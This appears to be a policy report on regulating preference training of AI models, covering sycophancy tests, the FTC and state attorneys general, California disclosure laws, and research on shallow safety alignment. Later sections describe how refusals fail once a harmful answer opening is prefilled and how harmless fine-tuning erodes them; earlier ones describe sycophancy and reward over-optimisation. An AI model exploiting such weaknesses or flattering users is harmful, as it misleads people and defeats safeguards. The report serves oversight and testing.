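Reward-model tests should include answers from late in training, when over-optimisation would appear. The company could save the policy at several points during training and ask people who did not supply the training judgments to compare the answers. On the invented curve, quality would be 1.6, 2.5 and 1.6 at d = 2, 5 and 8, while the reward model's score would rise throughout. The report should also give the method, the KL divergence and the number of comparisons, since each is hard to interpret without the others. If the company kept the saved versions, an auditor could repeat the comparisons with different people.

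A sycophancy test should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because a model that condemned everyone would have had a perfect score on the Reddit posts in Cheng and colleagues' study. The test should count hedged answers separately and include long conversations. It should also run with memory switched on, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Outsiders can run this test on a released model without the company's help, so a company that published false results would risk being caught. This makes sycophancy testing the easiest of the four duties to enforce, provided that the regulator keeps some of the questions secret and the duty covers model updates.

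OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. They describe it as a "north star" that the company is still adjusting its systems towards, so it may not describe how those systems behave now.

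Anthropic's document has a more direct role in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models and say that the text directly shapes how Claude behaves. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to generate training data and rank answers. An auditor could therefore ask to see how a particular passage affected those rankings, which would not be possible with a statement of principles that played no part in training.

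Outsiders had seen much of this material before Anthropic published it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025. Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. A regulator can't rely on this kind of discovery, because it took a persistent outsider and a model that had memorised the text, and only the company could confirm it was real.

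A specification can also be incomplete. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an online discussion of an earlier version, includes the objection that publishing the full text once means little without a commitment to keep doing so, because a company could later adopt a secret version without breaking any promise. It also notes that a more powerful model used only inside the company may follow different instructions. A law could address both points by requiring the company to state which models each version covers, keep old versions public, and tell the regulator about any unpublished instructions that override the text.

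## United States: consumer protection and state disclosure laws

In the United States, consumer-protection agencies address preference training through general laws against unfair and deceptive business conduct, which cover chatbots as they do other products. Several states also require AI companies to publish information about their products. Consumer-protection officials have asked companies more specific questions about human feedback than any of these state laws require them to answer, but companies usually respond in private.

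### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, a practice is unfair if it causes harm that consumers can't avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. Neither test depends on how a company built its product, but the FTC can demand that information when it investigates.

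In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The Washington Post published a partly redacted copy that July. Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) counts 49 questions and 17 classes of documents. The law firm Alston & Bird lists questions about the training process, the people involved, and the role of human feedback and oversight. According to The Regulatory Review, the FTC explicitly asked for more information on "reinforcement learning through human feedback". OpenAI also had to hand over its internal policies on supervising human reviewers and describe how it retrained and refined its models.

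The FTC's demand became public two weeks before Casper and colleagues posted their 2023 survey, and a full answer would probably have covered much of the human-feedback part of the survey's disclosure list. According to Search Engine Journal, the demand went back to June 2020, so it included the work on InstructGPT. But the FTC was investigating privacy, data security and false statements about real people, so its investigators might never have asked how often evaluators preferred answers that agreed with their own views.

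OpenAI's answers remain confidential. ArentFox Schiff notes that many FTC investigations end without action, and that the agency sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. The FTC does not appear to have published a letter, complaint or settlement in this case. It could still release some of what it learned, because the FTC Act lets it publish parts of an investigation when that serves the public interest. Publishing an account of how OpenAI chose and supervised its evaluators in 2022 would do the company little harm now that the models are obsolete.

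In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how they protect children and teenagers who treat chatbots as friends. The agency used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific enforcement purpose. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land. According to the FTC's published summary of the orders, its questions included how the companies "monetize user engagement", produce replies, develop characters, and test for harm before and after release.

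Human feedback is not on that list, although the full orders may include it. A company could answer the question about engagement by describing its subscriptions and advertising, without mentioning that it trains its model on users' ratings. A better question would be whether any training signal increases when users rate a reply highly, stay longer or come back. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from this study.

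In a third inquiry, the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, which it confirmed on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency had opened the investigation that summer. It plans to request information from the companies and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The same article notes that news reports had not identified the conduct under investigation. CBS News connects the investigation with wider worries about safety, including AI agents that escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, so it may not concern preference training.

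### The attorneys general on RLHF

In a letter dated 9 December 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) told 13 companies that RLHF can cause harm. The recipients included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and makers of companion apps. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) describes the letter as a demand for more quality control.

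The letter describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which may involve exploiting quirks in its evaluators. It warns that giving RLHF too much influence, for example by basing rewards on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can make a model more sycophantic. The attorneys general took this example from OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. Such accounts can be useful to law enforcement, so another company's lawyers might advise against writing one.

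The officials argue that sycophantic outputs may already break state laws, which require companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive conduct and protect children's privacy online. They cite press reports linking chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers, and to hospital admissions for psychosis. They also object to "delusional" outputs, which they define as anything false or likely to mislead the user. That definition covers even a wrong date, so it is too broad to serve as a legal standard without some threshold of harm.

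The first of the letter's 16 demands is that companies write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs and train everyone who provides feedback for RLHF in those policies. This could help paid evaluators notice when they are rewarding flattery, but it would not have prevented the letter's own example of failure, the GPT-4o update. The new signal in that update came from ordinary users, whom a company can't train. The demand also doesn't cover AI graders.

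Before release, companies must also run "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests for these outputs and publish the results. The attorneys general don't name a test or a pass mark. A company could therefore report that its model rarely praises violence and leave out how often it sides with users who are in the wrong. The measure that Cheng and colleagues later used would have made the demand more specific.

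The demand for recalls is modeled on ordinary product safety, and a footnote cites a federal agency's checklist for manufacturers. Recalling an assistant that runs on the company's own servers is easier than recalling a car. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. A recall is close to impossible once anyone can download a model's weights, because the company can't remove copies from other people's computers. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, a distinction the letter does not make.

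The attorneys general treat audits and outside evaluations separately. Auditors would examine the models, and state and federal regulators could review the audits. Academics and civil-society groups could evaluate systems before release, without retaliation, and publish their findings without the company's approval. These outside evaluations would address the concern that companies suppress embarrassing results, but the attorneys general do not specify what access evaluators would get, so a company could offer only black-box access.

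Several other demands would bring more of the training process into view:

| Demand | How it could help with preference training |
|---|---|
| After detecting sycophantic or delusional outputs, publish the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation | Outsiders would learn what the company thought the cause was |
| Report publicly on datasets, their sources and areas where a model could show sycophancy | Readers could see whether user ratings were among the data |
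| Keep decisions about model safety separate from revenue optimisation | Staff could reject a popular update without having to defend the lost income |
| Protect employees and contractors who raise concerns | Evaluators, who often work for contractors, could report bad instructions |
| Count complaints about sycophancy and publish the totals | A sudden rise after an update would be visible |

The first of these is the most valuable because it applies to fixes as well as launches and calls for a specific change. But a company has to publish only when it detects the fault, so one that never looks for sycophancy has nothing to report. The demand therefore works only if companies also have a duty to test for sycophancy.

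Refusing the requests in the attorneys general's letter is not in itself illegal, because the letter is not a statute. The attorneys general asked companies to email their commitments to four officials by 16 January 2026 but did not ask for the replies to be published, so a company could have accepted all 16 points without the public knowing. The pressure to comply comes from the possibility of a lawsuit, and Inside Investigator describes the letter as a threat of civil and criminal prosecution.

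Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that within 14 months, five wrongful-death lawsuits by families were settled and the FTC received a 67-page complaint. But a settlement ends a case before a court decides what caused the death, so these cases may change how companies behave without establishing anything about how they train their models.

### AB 2013 and the data behind a model

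California's AB 2013 comes closest of the state disclosure laws to covering preference data. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, or who substantially modifies one. It has no size threshold and covers releases back to January 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, according to a court's account of the law quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

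*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) covers the 12 topics that the summary must address. These include the sources of the data, their purpose in the system, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether it cleaned them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data.

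The statute counts fine-tuning as training, so a collection of preference pairs is a training dataset. If a dataset has labels, the developer must also describe their types. A company that trains on human comparisons should therefore have to report that it does so and roughly how many it used. But none of the 12 topics covers who the evaluators were, what the company told them to do, how often they agreed or how much their judgments counted towards the reward.

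This requires little detail. For example, an invented summary could cover several topics at once: "About 500,000 pairs of answers, labelled by preference, collected since 2023 from users and paid contractors." It would be equally true whether the contractors were doctors or untrained students, and whether users' ratings made up 1% or 40% of the reward.

The summaries published by OpenAI and xAI also use broad categories. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from users and human trainers, which it says it began collecting around 2018. The category for users and human trainers can include both carefully written example answers and careless thumbs-up ratings.

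The law usefully covers substantial updates, including fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works or performs, and the developer must post its summary before release. An update like the one to GPT-4o would probably qualify if a company released it today. But if the existing summary already listed information from users, the company could add a reward based on their ratings without changing the summary. In Shen and colleagues' terms, this is a specification gap, because the law covers where data came from, while the fault in the GPT-4o update lay in how the company used the data.

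AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows it to seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and the state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. One missing summary could cost a company up to $2,500 if counted once, or up to $2.5 billion if counted for each of a million Californian users, though judges can impose far less. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), published by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies working to comply.

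### Laws on frontier models and companions

Other state laws deal with catastrophic risks or emotional dependence, and they reach preference training mostly by accident.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Does it reach preference data? | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of training datasets | Partly: sources, amounts and types of label | None of its own | January 2026 |
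| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | No | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | That the user is talking to an AI, and the operator's suicide-prevention protocol | No | Private lawsuits, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if greater | January 2026 |
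| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and serious incidents | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Due January 2027 |

SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning only in defining which models are large enough to be covered. A developer must add the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the first training run. If the first run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later training took 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the later training brings the model under the law. The developer then has to publish how it handles catastrophic risk, but does not have to disclose what the reinforcement learning rewarded.

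The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. It excludes an assistant that encourages a million people to quarrel with their families, because the harm is spread over many separate conversations.

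Still, parts of SB 53 could be useful. Large developers must report serious incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a published framework some legal force. The law also protects whistleblowers, but its main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An evaluator at a labelling contractor who noticed instructions rewarding dangerous answers would probably not qualify for it. The attorneys general asked for broader protection.

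After amendments, New York's RAISE Act follows California's model more closely. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Like California's law, it doesn't require companies to disclose their evaluators or reward signals.

SB 243 regulates the products in which training for approval may do the most damage. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not ordinary customer service chatbots. Operators must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

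An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that provision. A California operator can therefore comply with SB 243 while training its chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, provided that it gives the required notices and blocks the prohibited content. China's companion rules kept an equivalent provision, which bans services designed to induce addiction.

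SB 243 instead gives injured users a right to sue, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for a regulator. Mills considers this significant and points to New York's companion statute and Connecticut's SB 5 as further limits on these products. More may follow, since Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August. She prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards to age checks and bans, and warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children.

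### Can a state make companies publish this?

xAI sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI makes three constitutional arguments. It claims that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It also argues that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague to follow.

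The free-speech argument depends heavily on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. The test for commercial speech is easier to meet and gives the state more room to make companies disclose facts about a product. California's attorney general calls the required disclosures "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

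On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, not the main constitutional questions.

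Both sides have a reasonable point about trade secrets. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A law on preference training would be harder to defend if it made companies publish their detailed instructions to evaluators, because a rival could copy them directly. If the court objects even to a high-level summary, a state that wanted those instructions would be wise to have companies give them confidentially to an inspector.

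Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports another recent ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges treated AI the same way, a law could fairly safely require companies to disclose the number of evaluators and the types of feedback, because these are facts about the company's own work. A duty to predict where a model "could exhibit" sycophancy, as the attorneys general proposed, would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

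Concerns about speech also come from outside the companies that want to avoid disclosure. After the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI, Senator Ted Cruz objected in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee that the agency's theories exceeded its authority and would regulate protected speech. A civil-liberties group has since raised a similar objection to the FTC's plans under a different administration.

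### Federal pre-emption

State laws also face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, seeking a single national AI policy. The order can't cancel state statutes, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. It also directed the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

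The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC believes people reasonably expect AI systems to aim for accurate and useful answers, partly because companies advertise them that way. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without disclosing it may therefore deceive consumers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a company that trains a model "surreptitiously" to distort factual answers for ideological reasons.

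The FTC (2026) singles out Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination, and argues that federal regulation overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Lawyers call this implied pre-emption, because Congress never expressly overrode the state law. Colorado had already repealed its original rules (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the FTC also objects to parts of the replacement.

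The argument threatens laws that change a model's answers more than laws that require developers to describe its training. AB 2013 doesn't require anyone to change a model's output. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans. SB 243 restricts what a chatbot may say, but a published rule against encouraging suicide is hard to describe as a hidden ideological goal. The executive order also excludes child-safety laws from the pre-emption legislation it recommends to Congress.

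The proposal could support disclosure of what companies train their models to pursue. Inside Privacy describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives". Suppose a company advertises honest advice but trains its assistant with rewards for keeping people on the app longer. That objective is undisclosed and conflicts with what users were told to expect. Reed Smith (2026) explains that under the proposal a company could protect itself by repeatedly and conspicuously disclosing which objectives its system puts ahead of accuracy. The company would then have to tell users something that AB 2013 lets it leave out.

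That protection has limits for users. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the technology's limitations, and OpenAI could argue that it never intended GPT-4o to flatter anyone. The FTC might answer that OpenAI deliberately added a reward for users' approval. A policy that left open whether choosing such a reward counts as deliberate steering would be weak against sycophancy, which usually arises because a company chose a reward without wanting all its effects.

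There are good reasons not to rely on the proposal. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) points out that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns ordinary false advertising. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government should not decide what is true. Their concern applies directly to preference training, because an agency that decides which answers are "distorted" could push companies to reward answers that the current administration likes, which is similar to China's use of safety labels.

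The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC had not committed to a date for a final version. Even a final policy statement would not bind the courts. AB 2013 was still in force in late November, though pre-emption remains a threat. xAI's case against the law rests on constitutional rights, not on a conflict with the FTC Act.

### Acting on outputs or on training

An advantage of consumer law is that states can enforce it without explaining why a model behaved as it did. The attorneys general describe a chatbot that told a user with a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental-health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. A state could bring a case with the transcript, the company's advertising and evidence of harm. It would not have to prove whether the model learned to give that advice from careless evaluators, user ratings or web text. The same law applies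 to models trained with human comparisons, AI feedback or future methods.

Consumer protection law works much less well for small harms spread over many people. Cheng and colleagues had to average over hundreds of participants to show that sycophantic chatbots make people surer they are in the right. No single user could prove that an honest assistant would have led them to apologize, and few would want to, since they liked the flattering answers better. A company defending itself against a claim of unfairness would also cite users' high ratings as evidence that the product benefits them.

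Disclosure laws could in principle reveal such a problem before anyone was hurt, but the American ones don't require companies to disclose the relevant facts. AB 2013 covers the datasets but not the reward. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover company procedures for other kinds of risk. The 2023 civil investigative demand sought more detail about RLHF than any of these laws, because an investigator can ask follow-up questions and insist on documents. But it covered only OpenAI, and the public still doesn't know what the company replied.

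Without new legislation, a state attorney general's office could test released assistants for sycophancy, which requires no cooperation from the companies, and then demand training records from the companies whose assistants did worst. Many state consumer laws already allow officials to require documents when they suspect a violation. The office could ask for the reward signals and their weights, the evaluators' instructions, and any objections that testers raised before launch.

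California could reach companies that no one is investigating by adding a thirteenth topic to AB 2013. Developers would have to disclose what they rewarded during fine-tuning and whether that included users' ratings, session lengths or return visits. The answer would fit in a paragraph and would not reveal evaluator instructions or exact weights. Developers would have to revise it when they added a signal like the one in the GPT-4o update.

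## Safety behaviour that is only shallow

The state attorneys general asked companies to test their models before release but did not say under what conditions. The conditions matter because a model can reliably refuse harmful requests in their usual form but fail when the situation changes slightly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces much of this weakness to safety training that, in the models studied, had mostly changed the first few words of an answer.

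### The first few words

The researchers compared the pre-trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. They used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Much of the models' safe behaviour came from these openings. The pre-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the pre-trained Gemma model to 85.4%. When the researchers made each answer begin with "I cannot fulfill", the rates fell to 5.4% and 2.7%, although neither model had received any safety training. Text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to help, and both models had already learned that pattern. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than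 to begin its answers with a refusal.

To test whether the trained models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer. They gave the pre-trained and trained versions of a model the request and the answer so far, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to each possible next token. This gave them a separate KL divergence for each position, whereas the training penalty uses one figure for the whole answer. For example, if the pre-trained model would start with a refusal 10% of the time and the trained one 99% of the time, the divergence at the first position is about 2.2, counting only two options, refusing and not refusing. If the pre-trained model would break off in the middle of a harmful answer 5% of the time and the trained one 10%, the divergence there is only 0.02. The real models showed this pattern, with high divergence over the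 first few tokens and much less afterwards.

The weakness is easy to miss because the chance of a harmful answer is the chance of starting one multiplied by the chance of continuing it. If a model starts a harmful answer 1% of the time and then continues 95% of the time, it gives a harmful answer to about 1% of requests and looks safe. If a change in conditions raises the chance of starting to 50%, the rate rises to 47.5%. A model that continued only 5% of the time would reach 2.5% under the same change. In the experiments, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% once an answer had got past its opening without a refusal.

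Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Ordinary training data contain almost no such answers because people don't naturally write them. The researchers added 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless ones, to the training of the Llama model. In tests where an answer had already begun harmfully, harmful results fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

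### Newer models and the cause

The models in that study are now obsolete, but later work finds the same weakness in newer ones. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested several model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models refused almost all harmful requests when asked directly, but very few once a harmful answer had begun. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into such answers, but its refusals also collapsed eventually, and the researchers conclude that deeper training of this kind only makes the failure happen later in the answer. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described safety training in current models as shallow. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, calls deeper training necessary but not sufficient.

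*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with up to about 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state before any visible thinking could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Turning the thinking on left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that an early decision isn't a fault when the request is obvious, but careful-sounding reasoning is still weak evidence of careful judgment.

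Explanations of the cause have become more precise. Qi and colleagues noted that in RLHF the reward model scores only answers that the policy writes. Once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start, so training has little to correct later in the answer. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a pre-trained model can already finish a refusal begun by someone else. When a model learns by imitation, the push towards the right next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that token. At the start of a refusal p might be 0.05, so the push is 0.95. Later in the answer, Lyu and colleagues measured p at around 0.5, which leaves about half the push. Their proof assumes p is close to 1, so it probably explains only part of the effect.

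Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also find that the training signal weakens as the answer goes on, but they give a different reason. Early tokens influence everything that follows, so the parameters that produce them receive corrections from many positions at once. On Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the trained and pre-trained models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on.

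A model whose refusals are shallow can still contain information about harm. Zhang and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy by reading the model's internal state at suitable points, even when the model went on writing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in some model families the decision to refuse depends on only a small part of this information. The link between the information and the output is weak, so further training can easily disturb it.

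### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Businesses often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. Qi and colleagues did this with three harmless tasks and then repeated the harmful requests. They also tried fine-tuning that kept the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's.

| Harmless task | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after ordinary fine-tuning | Llama-2 with first tokens protected | Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning |
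|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The figures are the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers. Gemma started at 1.8% and hardly changed, so the damage depends on the model as well as the task. Protecting the first tokens prevented most of the loss of safety in Llama. It barely affected performance on the first two tasks but lowered the fine-tuned model's mathematics score from 41.7% to 37.4%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops the idea by identifying which tokens a model's refusals rely on and protecting those.

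*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. After a little harmless fine-tuning, models that had given almost no harmful answers gave them to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Training examples chosen at random, or for having little conflict with safety, did damage comparable to that of the few unusual, conflicting examples that earlier work had blamed. A rule that made customers screen their training data for harmful content would therefore not prevent this. Repair is easier, because a few examples of refusals restored much of the lost safety behaviour.

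Fine-tuning on harmless data can affect a model's safety differently depending on the language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated the same 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and evaluated 357 small models. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English barely affected its refusals in English, but the version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original had. Some other models became more likely to refuse, in one case perhaps because the model was getting worse overall. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably show which models had become less safe, so a customer who checks only that the product still works, or tests only in English, could miss the problem.

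The same thing happens in medicine, where mistakes can harm patients. Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 on *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, while a medical model built from it scored 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the model it was built from, while three others were less safe. Specialising a model doesn't have to make it less safe, but a hospital can't assume that the developer took the care needed to keep it safe.

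### What 2,000 clean answers show

Suppose a company sends its model 2,000 harmful prompts, drawn independently from a large collection, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.15%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.15%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of prompts, gives the same answer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug regulation for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

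The bound holds only for prompts like those in the collection. In the 2024 experiments, the trained Llama model gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests in one test, which by the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 0.9%. But when its answers to the same requests already had a harmful opening, it failed about half the time.

The bound also depends on the prompts being independent. If the 2,000 prompts are 100 requests, each worded in 20 ways, and the model treats all the wordings alike, the bound is about 3%. If they cover 40 topics equally, each topic has only 50 prompts and a bound of about 6%. These figures assume that the judge detects every failure. A judge that missed one harmful answer in five would raise the overall bound from 0.15% to about 0.19%, and one that missed a whole category would leave the company with no bound for that category.

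Testers should also ask each question more than once, because models choose their words partly at random. A model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in 50 will pass a single trial 98% of the time, but will pass all 50 trials only 36% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such failures even with fixed prompts and cautious settings.

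A 0.15% failure rate may still produce many harmful answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries, so a million harmful requests at that rate would produce 1,500 harmful answers. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance of a failure unlike any seen so far. It extends the bound to users whose requests differ from the test in a known way, but companies rarely know in advance how their users' requests will differ.

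### The model and the product

Most people use a model through a product with other safeguards, such as a request filter and a classifier that checks answers, and these can make up for shallow safety behaviour in the model. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on four sets of harmful requests where the answer had already turned harmful. The model alone refused at most 1.3% of them, and deeper training raised this to 47% to 61%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier flagged 91% to 95%, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 96% or more.

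If a model fails half the time under some condition and a classifier catches 95% of the failures, the product fails 2.5% of the time. Anyone who downloads the model's weights gets a model that still fails half the time, because the classifier is a separate program that they can leave out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a similar distinction for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can detect misuse and withdraw access, but it can do neither once it releases the weights.

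Classifiers have their own faults. Llama Guard 4 flagged 13% of the harmless exam questions in one set. A classifier that runs only after the model has finished may act too late, after the user has read the answer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) warns that a classifier can lose accuracy without visible signs when users' requests change. A product's good score may therefore depend on a classifier that is getting worse.

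### Duties worth considering

The EU already requires adversarial testing for the most capable models, and a duty to test under shifted conditions would make such requirements more specific. The regulator would name the shifts, which could include other languages, long conversations, and requests whose harmful purpose the model has to infer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-tuned models refused every request with an explicit harmful aim but refused less reliably when they had to infer it. The company would publish a failure rate for each condition and give the prompts only to auditors, since a full list of the failures would help attackers. The test should also include harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that existing safety methods for reasoning models mostly made them refuse more requests of every kind, which would look like progress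 on a test with only harmful requests.

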